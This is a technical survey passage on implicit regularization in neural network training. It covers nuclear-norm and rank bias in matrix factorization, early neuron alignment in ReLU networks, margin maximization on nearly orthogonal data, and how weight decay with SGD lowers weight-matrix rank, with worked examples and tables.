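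Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, recovered a 50 × 50 matrix of rank two from 300 random linear measurements when the initial weights and step size were small, even though their factors could represent a matrix of any rank. The solutions had nearly the smallest possible nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values). Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient flow finds the solution of smallest nuclear norm as the initial weights shrink to zero. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, provided the solutions converge to an exact fit in that limit.

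Minimising the nuclear norm often gives a low-rank matrix, so the conjecture was hard to distinguish from a preference for low rank itself. Arora and colleagues separated the two by completing 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 from varying numbers of entries. With many entries, gradient descent recovered the true matrix, which was also the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. With fewer entries, it reached solutions with lower effective rank and higher nuclear norm than the solution that minimised the nuclear norm. They also extended the proof for commuting measurements to any depth, but depth changed the solution in their experiments, so results for the commuting case do not reliably carry over to the general one.

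*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) gives a 2 × 2 matrix completion example in which the preference for a small nuclear norm conflicts with the preference for low rank. The off-diagonal entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry z is unknown. Every exact completion has determinant −1, so its two singular values multiply to one. At z = 0 both are 1, and the nuclear norm is smallest. As |z| grows, one singular value goes to infinity and the other to zero, so the matrix approaches rank one.

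Gradient flow from balanced weights never changes the sign of the determinant of AW. Under common random initialisations, the determinant starts positive with probability one half. In that case, the product of the diagonal entries stays above the product of the off-diagonal entries, which tends to 1 as the loss tends to zero. The bottom-right entry tends to 0, so z must grow without limit. Every norm of AW therefore goes to infinity, while its effective rank falls towards one. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss does tend to zero for two layers that start with AW equal to a small positive multiple of the identity.

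This example does not strictly contradict the nuclear-norm conjecture, because the conjecture assumes that the solutions converge to a finite matrix. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gives a counterexample that meets this assumption. In a 4 × 4 completion problem, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm has rank two and nuclear norm 400, but gradient flow from vanishingly small weights converges to a rank-one solution with nuclear norm 20,002.

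Li and colleagues also described the path that leads to such solutions. For symmetric factorisations AW = UUᵀ, gradient flow from vanishingly small weights first follows a rank-one path along the top eigenvector of the negative gradient at zero. If the best rank-one matrix on this path does not minimise the loss, gradient flow eventually leaves it along the top eigenvector of the new negative gradient, which raises the rank to two. This process repeats until the solution fits the data. The argument for the later stages needs further assumptions about how gradient flow approaches each intermediate solution. The procedure is greedy and need not find the lowest possible rank, so the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the bias as a heuristic for rank minimisation.

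The initial weights must be very small for this to work with two layers. Arora and colleagues drew theirs with a standard deviation of 0.001, and dividing it by two and then by four still changed the two-layer solutions.

### How ReLU neurons align while the loss stays flat

ReLU networks with tiny initial weights also begin with a period in which the loss hardly changes. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, found that during this period the neurons' weight vectors turn towards a few directions set by the training data. This is called early alignment or condensation.

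Take a network with one output, no separate biases and squared error. While the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero, so each residual is close to its label. For a weight vector w, define

D(w) = (1/n) · (the sum of y_i x_i over the examples with w·x_i > 0).

Gradient flow then gives

dw_j/dt = a_j D(w_j) and da_j/dt = w_j·D(w_j).

The neurons hardly affect each other, because the only link between them is the output, which is near zero. If the weights start balanced, which here means |a_j| = ‖w_j‖, they stay balanced and a_j never changes sign. Write w_j as its length times a unit vector u_j. For a neuron with a positive output weight, the equations become

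d‖w_j‖/dt = ‖w_j‖ (u_j·D(w_j)) and du_j/dt = D(w_j) − (u_j·D(w_j)) u_j.

For a negative output weight, both right-hand sides change sign.

The length of w_j grows at a rate proportional to itself, but it does not appear in the equation for the neuron's direction. A neuron that starts with length ε therefore takes time of order log(1/ε) to grow large enough to affect the loss, while the time it takes to turn does not depend on ε. If ε is small enough, the neurons finish turning before the loss falls.

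The direction equation is gradient ascent on the unit sphere for the function

G(u) = (1/n) · [y_1 max(0, u·x_1) + … + y_n max(0, u·x_n)],

or gradient descent if the output weight is negative. D depends only on which examples are active, meaning w·x_i > 0, so it takes finitely many values. If u is a strict local maximum or minimum of G, then removing from D(u) its part in the span of the inputs perpendicular to u leaves a multiple of u. Only finitely many combinations of active and perpendicular inputs exist, so G has finitely many such maxima and minima. Neurons converge to such directions however wide the network is, except for those that become inactive on all examples and stop moving. With a smooth activation, all neurons would share the single direction Xᵀy, as in the first gradient step. ReLU allows several directions because different neurons can have different active examples.

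Maennel and colleagues proved that, as the scale ε of the initial weights tends to zero, for all but a negligible set of initial weights, training leads to one of finitely many functions that depend on the data but not on the network's width. They trained a network of 200 neurons on five points on a line, with labels 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. With small initial weights, the network usually learned to join neighbouring points with straight lines, while larger initial weights gave curved pieces.

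The number of directions is finite but not necessarily small. The upper bound on the number of sets of active examples grows like n^d, and neurons that point in d or more different directions can give W full rank. In the experiments, the number of directions was much smaller than the bound and depended on both the labels and the inputs.

### Following training to the end

The derivation of early alignment holds only while the outputs are small, and results about the final weights need stronger assumptions on the data. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) studies regression with orthonormal inputs. It assumes nonzero labels, unequal sums of squares for the positive and negative labels, and small balanced initial weights.

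For such inputs, consider a neuron with a positive output weight that starts active on every positively labelled example. The negatively labelled examples on which it is active push it away until it is inactive on them, and it then aligns with

D₊ = (1/n) · (the sum of y_i x_i over the positive labels).

A neuron that starts active on only some of the positive examples aligns with the sum over those examples, which is shorter than D₊. It never becomes active on the other positive examples, because the inputs are perpendicular and the examples it is active on do not move it towards the others. Its length grows at a slower exponential rate, so it is still tiny when the neurons along D₊ have grown large enough to fit the positive labels, which removes the residuals that drove its growth. Neurons with negative output weights fit the negative labels in the same way. The two groups fit their labels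 in separate stages, with a plateau in the loss between them.

Boursier and colleagues proved that the training loss converges to zero and that, as the initial weights shrink to zero, the final network has the smallest total squared weight norm of any network that fits the data. The weight vectors in its first layer point in only two directions. For ten examples, six with label 1 and four with label −1, the two largest squared singular values of the first-layer weight matrix W tend to √6 and √4, the rest tend to zero, and the stable rank tends to about 1.8.

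The theorem requires at least one neuron of each sign to start active on all the examples whose labels have that sign. The probability that a random neuron has a positive output weight and is active on all six positive examples is 1/128. With 60 positive examples, it would be 1/2⁶¹. The width needed for random weights to meet this condition therefore grows exponentially with the number of examples.

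Exactly perpendicular inputs are rare, but random inputs in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, studied this case for networks of one or two ReLU neurons with fixed output weights. For inputs with equal variance in all directions and labels of comparable sizes, their theorem requires d to be at least of order n². Gradient descent then ends close to the solution of smallest norm but does not reach it, leaving a distance of order √(n/d). This supports the small-norm conclusion for nearly perpendicular inputs, but the networks are too small to test for low rank because W has at most two rows.

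Classification allows a milder condition on the initial directions. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Mallada and Vidal, 2023) assumes that any two inputs with the same label have a positive dot product and any two with different labels have a negative one. Under this assumption, a neuron with a positive output weight that starts active on just one positive example becomes active on all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, because moving towards one positive example also increases its dot product with the others. This takes time at most of order log n / √μ, where μ is the smallest absolute cosine between two inputs.

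From then on, all the neurons in this group receive multiples of the same update vector at each moment. The same holds for the neurons on the negative side. Under the logistic or exponential loss, the weights grow without limit, so the initial differences become negligible and the stable rank of W ends at 2 or below.

Maennel and colleagues analysed alignment in the limit of vanishing initial weights, whereas Min and colleagues covered weights of finite size. These weights must still be extremely small, of order exp(−(n/√μ) log n)/√m. With 100 examples and μ = 0.25, the exponential alone is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, ignoring constants, which is too small for ordinary floating-point numbers. Min and colleagues' experiments on MNIST digits used ordinary random weights with a small variance, without balancing, and still agreed with the theory.

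Early alignment can also stop a network from fitting its training data. Maennel and colleagues gave a case with inputs inside the unit ball, an extra constant input that supplies the biases, and only positive labels. G then has a single extremal direction, and neurons pointing in that direction are active on every example. As the initial weights tend to zero, the network behaves like one neuron, which generally cannot match the labels. Small but nonvanishing initial weights avoid this because some neurons have not yet aligned when the loss starts to fall, and they can grow later.

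*Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024), by Boursier and Flammarion, proves that such a failure can be permanent. In its example with three training points, the network's output stays close to that of a single neuron, max(0, β*·x), and the loss never reaches zero, although the network has enough neurons to reach it.

More data can have a similar effect. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) proves, for a restricted data model, that a network of any width ends close to the ordinary least-squares solution once n exceeds about d³ log d. Such a network avoids fitting the noise when the labels are a linear function plus noise, but it performs poorly when the target is far from linear.

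Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, note that other proofs of this kind rely on similarly restrictive data, such as labels generated by a single neuron. Their theorem avoids such restrictions but relies on noise, weight decay and very wide networks. Extending early alignment to ReLU networks with more than two layers is largely an open problem, according to *Compressive Sensing* (2026).

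### Two inputs at an obtuse angle

The results for linear networks suggested that gradient flow might also minimise rank in ReLU networks. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, disproved this with two training examples. The inputs x_1 and x_2 lie in a plane at an angle φ between 90° and 180°. The labels y_1 and y_2 are two-dimensional vectors that are not multiples of each other, and all four vectors have length one. The network has two neurons and two outputs:

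f(x) = v_1 max(0, w_1·x) + v_2 max(0, w_2·x).

Setting w_1 = x_1 − x_2 and w_2 = −w_1 gives a solution with a rank-one W. The first neuron is then active only on x_1 and the second only on x_2, so the network fits both labels when v_1 is a suitable multiple of y_1 and v_2 is a suitable multiple of y_2. A linear network could not fit these labels with a rank-one W, because its two outputs would be multiples of each other.

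Gradient flow from small weights does not reach this solution. The theorem requires each v_j to start with length below 1/2, and each w_j with length below both 1/2 and (√3/2)cos(φ/2). If the loss then converges to zero, W has rank two. The proof assumes that W ends with rank one and derives a contradiction.

Since the labels are not multiples of each other, the two neurons' responses to the two inputs cannot be proportional. Each neuron must therefore be active on at least one input, and w_1 and w_2 cannot point in the same direction. If W has rank one, they must point in opposite directions. Two opposite neurons cannot both be active on the same input, so each is active on only one. We call the neuron that ends up active on x_1 neuron 1.

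Only inputs on which neuron 1 is active contribute to the gradient for w_1. If neuron 1 became inactive on both inputs, w_1 would never move again, so this case is ruled out. Once neuron 1 is permanently active on x_1 alone, w_1 can move only parallel to x_1. The neuron may have been in this state from the start, or it may have been active on both inputs and then become inactive on x_2.

If neuron 1 was active on x_1 alone from the start, the final w_1 is its tiny initial value plus a multiple of x_1, so it points almost along x_1. If neuron 1 was first active on both inputs, w_1 was perpendicular to x_2 when the neuron became inactive on x_2. Because the angle between the inputs is obtuse, moving towards x_1 then makes w_1·x_2 negative, so the neuron stays inactive on x_2. The final w_1 lies between x_1 and the direction perpendicular to x_2, so any turn away from x_1 is towards x_2. By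 the same argument, w_2 is either close to x_2 or turned from it towards x_1.

Two vectors in these positions can be opposite only if the initial weights have tilted them away from each other. Gradient flow keeps ‖w_j‖² − ‖v_j‖² constant, and fitting a label of length one requires ‖w_j‖‖v_j‖ to be at least 1, so each final w_j is longer than √3/2. The bound on the initial length then limits this tilt to less than 90° − φ/2 for each vector. The angle between w_1 and w_2 is therefore less than φ + 2(90° − φ/2) = 180°, so they cannot be opposite.

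In many cases, the final W is not close to rank one. In a further theorem, v_1 and v_2 are initially zero and the w_j are tiny, with random directions. If φ = 120°, then with probability at least 2/9 the loss converges to zero and w_1 and w_2 end up at an angle between 60° and 150°, with lengths between 0.87 and 1.43. If each neuron starts active on a different input, w_1 ends up close to x_1 and w_2 close to x_2 because the initial weights are tiny. The stable rank is then about 2/(1 + |cos φ|), which is 1.33 at 120°, close to 2 near a right angle and close to 1 when the inputs are nearly opposite.

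Timor and colleagues tested an angle of about 90.6° with initial vectors of length 10⁻⁴. Of 288 runs, 79 reached a loss below 10⁻⁴, and W had rank two and a stable rank well above one in all 79. The theorem does not cover the other 209 runs, because it applies only when the loss converges to zero.

The example shows that gradient flow does not always minimise rank, but it is little evidence about whether W has low rank in large networks. A 2 × 2 matrix can have at most two independent directions, and the network uses both. In the theorem for perpendicular inputs, neurons also specialise in different examples and W also ends with two directions, but two is small compared with the number of inputs. The rank depends on how many different groups of examples the large neurons end up active on, and on how many dimensions those neurons' directions span.

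Timor and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks much deeper than needed to fit the data, solutions with the smallest weight norm or the largest margin have weight matrices with low stable rank on average.

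## Maximising the margin on nearly orthogonal data

In classification, W can end up with low rank even when the initial weights are large. The usual losses never reach zero, so without weight decay the weights keep growing and eventually become much larger than their initial values. The final rank then depends on the direction in which the weights grow.

### Why the margin grows during training

Let the labels y_i be +1 or −1. The margin of example i is q_i = y_i f(x_i), which is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. The exponential loss averages e^(−q_i) over the examples. The logistic loss averages log(1 + e^(−q_i)), which is almost equal to e^(−q_i) when the margin is large.

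Suppose the network has no biases and its activation is ReLU or leaky ReLU, which returns z for positive z and γz for negative z, with a slope γ between 0 and 1. Let θ be the vector of all trained weights and ρ its Euclidean norm. Multiplying θ by a positive constant c multiplies the output by c^p, where p is 1 if only the first layer trains and 2 if both layers do. When ρ is large, the examples with the smallest margin contribute most of the loss, so for a given ρ the loss is lowest when θ points in a direction that makes the smallest margin large. The normalised margin is the smallest margin divided by ρ^p.

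Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, turned this observation into a theorem. Let S be the sum of e^(−q_i) over the examples, and define a smoothed margin

M = log(1/S) / ρ^p.

M lies below the normalised margin by at most log n / ρ^p, a gap that vanishes as the weights grow. Once S falls below 1, the network classifies every training example correctly, and from then on M never decreases under gradient flow. The proof splits the motion of θ into a part that lengthens it and a part that turns it, and derives

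d(log M)/dt ≥ p · ‖d(θ/ρ)/dt‖² / (d(log ρ)/dt).

M therefore rises whenever θ turns. Because M cannot exceed the largest possible normalised margin, θ can turn only a limited amount as ρ grows.

Once θ has almost stopped turning, it points nearly along its own velocity. That velocity is a sum of the vectors y_i∇f(x_i), where ∇f(x_i) holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the trained weights, and each vector has a weight proportional to e^(−q_i). Examples whose margins pull ahead of the smallest soon have negligible weight. If we rescale the limiting direction so that the smallest margin is 1, it satisfies

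θ = λ_1 y_1∇f(x_1) + … + λ_n y_n∇f(x_n),

where no multiplier λ_i is negative, and λ_i is zero unless q_i = 1. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

Solving this problem is equivalent to finding the direction with the largest normalised margin. Lyu and Li proved that every limit point of the direction of θ satisfies the KKT conditions. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, credit Ji and Telgarsky with proving that the direction converges.

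Convergence is slow, because ρ grows only like (log t)^(1/p). When Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST with a constant step size, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. With a step size that grew as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012, but by then the training loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

The relevant margin also depends on the optimiser. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the theorem to steepest descent in any norm, and the margin then uses that norm instead of the Euclidean one.

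### Stationary points with a smaller margin

Every solution with the largest margin satisfies the KKT conditions. The converse holds for a linear classifier, as *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks* (2023) notes, but for a ReLU network a point that satisfies the conditions may not be even a local optimum.

Vardi and colleagues proved this with two training inputs, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both labelled +1, and a network of two ReLU neurons with trainable output weights. Suppose neuron 1 starts active on both inputs with a positive output weight, while neuron 2 starts inactive on both. Neuron 2 receives no gradient and never moves, so neuron 1 has to fit both examples. Rescaled to a margin of 1, neuron 1 ends with weight vector (0, 2) and output weight 2, for a squared norm of 8. Two neurons that each pointed along one input would reach the same margin with a squared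 norm of about 3.9.

If the initial directions are uniformly random, the two neurons start this way, in either order, with probability about 0.6%. Moving the inputs closer to opposite directions can make the ratio between the two norms arbitrarily large.

Here the solution with the smaller margin has the lower rank. Its W approaches rank one because neuron 2 becomes negligible as neuron 1 grows, while the solution with the largest margin has rank two. By contrast, Vardi and colleagues proved that in fully connected linear networks with one output, gradient flow reaches the largest margin and every weight matrix approaches rank one.

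### Nearly orthogonal inputs with leaky ReLU

Frei and colleagues identified data for which every KKT point has the largest margin and a W of rank at most two. Their network uses leaky ReLU and trains only the first layer. Each output weight stays at 1/√m or −1/√m, which divides the neurons into positive and negative ones. If all inputs have the same length R, the theorem requires

|x_i·x_j| ≤ γ³R² / (3n) for every pair of different inputs.

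Inputs of unequal length need a stricter bound. Standard normal inputs have squared lengths close to d, while the largest dot product between two of them is of order √(d log n). The condition therefore holds when d is at least of order n², up to a logarithmic factor and a constant that grows like 1/γ⁶. With 100 examples, d would have to be about 90 million for γ = 0.5 and more than a trillion for γ = 0.1.

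The proof starts from the KKT conditions, which give each neuron the form

w_j = a_j · [λ_1 y_1 σ′(w_j·x_1) x_1 + … + λ_n y_n σ′(w_j·x_n) x_n],

where σ′ is 1 if the dot product is positive and γ if it is negative. Taking the dot product of w_j with x_i gives one term that contains ‖x_i‖² and n − 1 terms that contain small dot products between different inputs. The term with ‖x_i‖² determines the sign as long as λ_i is not much smaller than the other multipliers.

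Most of the proof therefore bounds the multipliers. If the largest multiplier were too large, its example would have a margin above 1, but a positive multiplier requires a margin of exactly 1. Given this upper bound, a very small λ_i would leave example i with a margin below 1, because the other examples contribute too little to it. For inputs of length R, all the multipliers lie between 1/(2R²) and 3/(2γ²R²).

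It follows that w_j·x_i has the same sign as a_j y_i. All positive neurons then have the same values of σ′ on every example, so the formula gives them the same weight vector v:

v = (1/√m) · [the sum of λ_i x_i over positive labels − γ times the sum over negative labels].

The negative neurons share a vector u, for which the two labels swap roles. W therefore has only two distinct rows, so its rank is at most two. Once the signs are fixed, the margins are linear in v and u, so the problem is convex. It has a single solution.

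Frei and colleagues also proved that gradient flow reaches the required loss from any initial weights, so the result does not need the small initial weights that early alignment requires, although the influence of large ones takes longer to become negligible. The leaky slope helps because every neuron receives some gradient from every example, so none can stop updating as neuron 2 did in the ReLU example.

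The network's decision boundary is linear. With m₊ positive and m₋ negative neurons, the output is

f(x) = [m₊ σ(v·x) − m₋ σ(u·x)] / √m.

Leaky ReLU is strictly increasing, and multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The network's output is therefore positive exactly when m₊(v·x) exceeds m₋(u·x), which is a linear condition on x. The network can still fit any training labels, because a linear boundary can separate nearly orthogonal inputs however they are labelled.

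Whether a linear boundary helps depends on the data. If each class is a normal cluster, with centres μ and −μ, the best possible boundary is linear. Frei and colleagues also consider four clusters. The clusters centred at μ_1 and −μ_1 have one label, and those at μ_2 and −μ_2 have the other, with μ_1 and μ_2 perpendicular and equally long. Every linear classifier has a test error of 50% on this data. In high enough dimensions the training inputs are still nearly orthogonal, so a network trained by gradient flow fits the training set perfectly but does no better than guessing on new data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved that ReLU networks trained on similar data also become vulnerable to small changes in the input.

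### Orthonormal inputs worked through

The multipliers are easy to calculate when the n inputs are orthonormal, half of them have each label, and half of the neurons are positive. For a positively labelled example, v·x_i = λ_i/√m and u·x_i = −γλ_i/√m. Leaky ReLU multiplies the negative value by another factor of γ. Adding up the m/2 neurons of each kind gives a margin of

(λ_i/2) + (γ²λ_i/2) = λ_i(1 + γ²)/2.

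The margin must be 1, so λ_i = 2/(1 + γ²). The calculation for negative labels is the same.

The vectors v and u have equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between them is −2γ/(1 + γ²). Half of the rows of W equal v and half equal u, so the two squared singular values are in the ratio (1 + γ)² to (1 − γ)². This gives a stable rank of

2(1 + γ²) / (1 + γ)².

| Leaky slope γ | Angle between v and u | Stable rank | Effective rank | Squared norm kept by the best rank-one approximation |
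|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91° | 1.96 | 2.00 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 101° | 1.67 | 1.96 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 143° | 1.11 | 1.38 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 174° | 1.003 | 1.02 | 99.7% |

The stable rank tends to 1 as γ approaches 1, where the activation becomes linear, and to 2 as γ approaches 0. The leading input direction is the sum of y_i x_i, which is also the direction the first gradient step adds. The other direction is the sum of the inputs x_i, which does not depend on the labels.

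In this balanced case, the decision boundary has the largest margin of any linear classifier. The margin is smaller when the numbers of positive and negative neurons are unequal. With three positive neurons for every negative one and γ = 0.1, it is 89% of the largest linear margin. Frei and colleagues' general bound guarantees only 34% for these values.

### Why ReLU keeps more directions

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (Kou, Chen and Gu, 2023) studies gradient descent with finite steps on nearly orthogonal data, again with fixed output weights. With leaky ReLU and small enough initial weights and steps, the stable rank of the positive neurons' rows tends to 1, as does that of the negative neurons' rows. This agrees with the rank of two found for gradient flow. In the orthonormal example with γ = 0.1, each group of identical rows has a stable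 rank of 1, while the whole matrix has a stable rank of 1.67.

The proof writes each neuron as its initial vector plus a combination of the training inputs and tracks the coefficients. After a finite time, the sign of w_j·x_i matches that of a_j y_i for every neuron and example, and neurons with the same sign of a_j receive the same updates. The differences between neurons in each group then stay bounded while their lengths grow like log t, so the group's stable rank approaches 1 at a rate of 1/log t. Kou and colleagues had to assume that the direction of W converges to show that the limit is a KKT point.

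For ReLU, they proved only that the stable rank of each group stays below a constant. If the inputs are orthonormal, a positive neuron that starts inactive on a positively labelled example stays inactive on it, as in the regression setting of Boursier and colleagues. Among the positively labelled examples, each positive neuron therefore stays active on only the random half where it started active. Kou and colleagues showed that the stable rank of each group then tends to about 2, and that of the whole matrix to a value between 16/9 and 9.

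The rank is much higher than these low values. If k examples have positive labels and the network is very wide, the largest squared singular value of the positive neurons' rows is k + 1 times each of the other k − 1 nonzero ones. The stable rank of these rows is therefore 2k/(k + 1), but their rank is k. The table compares the two activations for 100 orthonormal inputs with balanced labels.

| Activation | Rank of W | Effective rank | Stable rank |
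|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, γ = 0.1 | 2 | 1.96 | 1.67 |
| ReLU | 100 | 27 | 3.9 |

The ReLU solution also has twice the smallest possible squared norm. If every positive neuron were active on all the positively labelled examples, and every negative neuron on all the negatively labelled ones, the norm would be smaller and W would have rank two. Gradient descent never makes this change, because neurons receive no gradient from examples on which they are inactive.

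Boursier and colleagues found only two directions because they trained both layers from tiny weights. Growth then compounds, so the fastest-growing neurons outgrow the rest. When the output weights are fixed, growth does not compound, and neurons active on different subsets of the data all remain large.

Kou and colleagues' experiments matched this contrast. They trained networks with 10,000 neurons on 20 inputs drawn from 40 perpendicular unit vectors, and the stable rank approached 1 for leaky ReLU with large slopes and 2 for ReLU. On MNIST, with 1,000 neurons, the stable rank fell quickly to a small value only when the initial weights were small enough. Widening the network from 10 neurons raised both the stable rank and the test accuracy at first, but beyond a certain width neither changed much.

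### How soon the rank falls

The rank-two theorem describes the limit of infinite training time, so Frei and colleagues also analysed ordinary gradient descent with the logistic loss and a smoothed leaky ReLU. On nearly orthogonal data, if the step size is small and the initial weights are much smaller than the step size, a single step reduces the stable rank from order min(m, d) to at most a constant, and the stable rank stays below that constant for the rest of training. The constant does not depend on the width, the input dimension or the number of examples.

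The first step has this effect because the gradient is nearly rank one and the initial weights are too small to matter. Later in training, the examples' losses shrink at similar rates, so no small group of examples dominates the updates. Every neuron therefore keeps a large component along the sum of y_i x_i, and the spectral norm stays large relative to the Frobenius norm.

However, the constant in the proof is very large. For inputs of equal length and γ = 0.1, it is about 26 million, so the bound is informative only for matrices with more rows and more columns than that.

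In experiments, the stable rank also falls in much smaller networks. Frei and colleagues trained a network with 512 neurons on 100 examples from two Gaussian clusters, with 15% of the labels flipped. The stable rank fell further with smaller initial weights and in higher dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, a step size of 0.32 produced most of the fall in the first step, while a step size of 0.01 needed longer training.

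A test on CIFAR-10 went beyond the theory. The network had 512 ReLU neurons with biases, and stochastic gradient descent trained both layers for a million steps. A random matrix the size of the first-layer weight matrix has a stable rank of about 260. With TensorFlow's default initialisation, the stable rank of the first-layer weights fell only late in training and never below 74.0. With initial first-layer weights 50 times smaller, it dropped rapidly to a minimum of 3.25. It started to rise again when the gap between training and test accuracy began to widen, and it exceeded 10 only as the network overfitted. The results are averages over five runs.

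Training and test accuracy were nearly the same for both initialisations, so the large difference in stable rank had little effect on performance. The low stable ranks may also partly reflect the images. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, so all the images share a large component along the average image. Sonthalia and colleagues found this kind of dominant input direction in gradients.

### Correlated inputs and low dimensions

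The near-orthogonality condition implies that the inputs are linearly independent, so it can hold for at most d examples, where d is the input dimension. The full CIFAR-10 and MNIST training sets are too large to satisfy it. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images with 3,072 input values each, and MNIST has 60,000 with 784.

With more examples than dimensions, a linear boundary may not be able to fit the training labels. For example, no line separates the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) from (0, 1) and (0, −1). A leaky ReLU network without biases can fit these labels, but only if its positive neurons, or its negative ones, point in more than one direction. The argument that bounded the rank then no longer applies, although this doesn't by itself imply a high rank, since W can have rank at most two here.

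The argument can also fail when the data are linearly separable. If the inputs have large inner products with one another, the other examples can contribute more to w_j·x_i than example i does, and some examples may have multipliers of zero. Neurons with the same output weight can then respond differently to the same example, and the KKT conditions do not require their weight vectors to be equal.

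Correlation between inputs does no harm if it agrees with the labels, as in the classification result of Min and colleagues. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) covers another such case, where the data are linearly separable and every input x is paired with −x, which has the opposite label. Gradient flow on a leaky ReLU network then converges to the linear classifier with the largest margin.

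Regression with squared error shows a similar contrast between the activations. Lai and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Vardi and Shamir that, for a single leaky ReLU neuron, gradient flow that fits the data ends at the solution of smallest norm. For a single ReLU neuron, this can fail with just three examples in three dimensions, although the weights still move at most twice the distance to the nearest exact fit.

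## Weight decay and noise as sources of low rank

Weight decay can lower the rank of W regardless of the training data, because it gradually erases the random initial weights and the older updates. This leaves a sum of recent gradients, and a gradient computed on few examples has low rank.

### Why old updates fade

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient on a small random batch of B training examples instead of the whole training set. With one output and squared error, a single example i moves W in the direction

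r_i p_i x_iᵀ,

where r_i is the residual and p_i is a column with one entry a_j σ′(w_j·x_i + b_j) per neuron. A column times a row has rank one. Another loss or more outputs would change only the column, and every row would still be a multiple of x_i. A batch gradient averages B such matrices, so its rank is at most B. This count is exact at every step of training, whereas the first gradient on the whole training set is only approximately of rank one.

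Let G_t be the batch gradient of the loss at step t, without the penalty. Each step multiplies W by 1 − ηλ and subtracts ηG_t, so the last k steps before step T give

W_T = (1 − ηλ)^k W_{T−k} − η[G_{T−1} + (1 − ηλ)G_{T−2} + … + (1 − ηλ)^(k−1) G_{T−k}].

The bracket contains k matrices of rank at most B, so its rank is at most kB. The first term contains the initial weights and all earlier updates, and it shrinks roughly like e^(−ηλk). If the norm of W has settled, then k = log(1/ε)/(ηλ) steps reduce the first term to a fraction ε of the norm of W. W is then within relative error ε of a matrix whose rank is at most about B log(1/ε)/(ηλ).

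Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, turned this argument into a theorem. For a fully connected layer and late enough in training, some matrix of rank at most

B log(2/ε) / (ηλ)

approximates W with relative error at most ε, in any matrix norm. The theorem requires a differentiable loss, ηλ below 1, and a ratio of consecutive norms ‖W_{T−1}‖/‖W_T‖ that tends to 1. It needs no assumption about the data, the initial weights or how well the network fits. (Galanti and colleagues write the penalty as λ‖W‖², so their λ is half the one used here.)

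The condition on the norms rules out weights that decay to zero. Weight decay alone would shrink W without changing its rank, so new gradients have to replace what it removes.

### When the bound says something

An update fades to about a third of its size over 1/(ηλ) steps. The rank bound is this number of steps multiplied by the batch size and a logarithm. The table gives this bound, at a relative error of 0.1, for the first layer of a network with 10,000 neurons and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. The rank of this layer's weight matrix cannot exceed 3,072, the number of inputs.

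| Batch size B | Learning rate η | Weight decay λ | 1/(ηλ) | Bound on the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 100 | 1,198 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.016 | 625 | 11,234 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 20,000 | 7.7 million |

With tiny batches and strong weight decay, the theorem guarantees that about 1,200 directions account for 99% of the squared norm. The last row uses ordinary settings for image classification, where the bound is about 2,500 times too large to be informative.

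The middle row comes from a test in which Galanti and colleagues checked that their bound can fall below the width of a real network, using one with two hidden layers of 10,000 neurons. At a relative error of 0.3, the bound is 7,114, and the matrix between those layers has 10,000 rows and columns. But a random matrix of that size with independent normal entries is already within 14% of a rank-7,114 matrix in Frobenius norm, so at these settings the theorem does not distinguish trained weights from random ones.

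The bound is loose because it counts every example in every recent batch as a new direction. In the first layer, updates reuse the same n training inputs, so their sum has rank at most n, however many steps it covers. The count also ignores that gradients from different examples may point in similar directions.

### Experiments that vary one setting at a time

The theorem still predicts that smaller batches, larger learning rates and stronger weight decay should all lower the rank, and that this effect should disappear without weight decay. Galanti and colleagues tested these predictions mainly on ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 for 500 passes through the data. They varied one setting at a time. They measured the rank of a matrix as the number of singular values above one thousandth of the largest, and averaged this number over the layers.

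All three trends appeared. With λ = 0, changing the batch size had almost no effect on the rank. The same patterns held in fully connected networks, VGG-16 and a small vision transformer, and adding momentum to SGD did not remove them.

These results support the direction of the effect more than the formula. The learning rate fell by a factor of ten at three points during training of the convolutional and fully connected networks, so 1/(ηλ) and the bound were a thousand times larger at the end than at the start. A count of recent updates also does not explain how the singular values changed. They formed a group of large values and a group of small ones, and the number in each group hardly depended on the batch size. Smaller batches made the large values larger and the small values smaller, so more of the small ones fell below the threshold.

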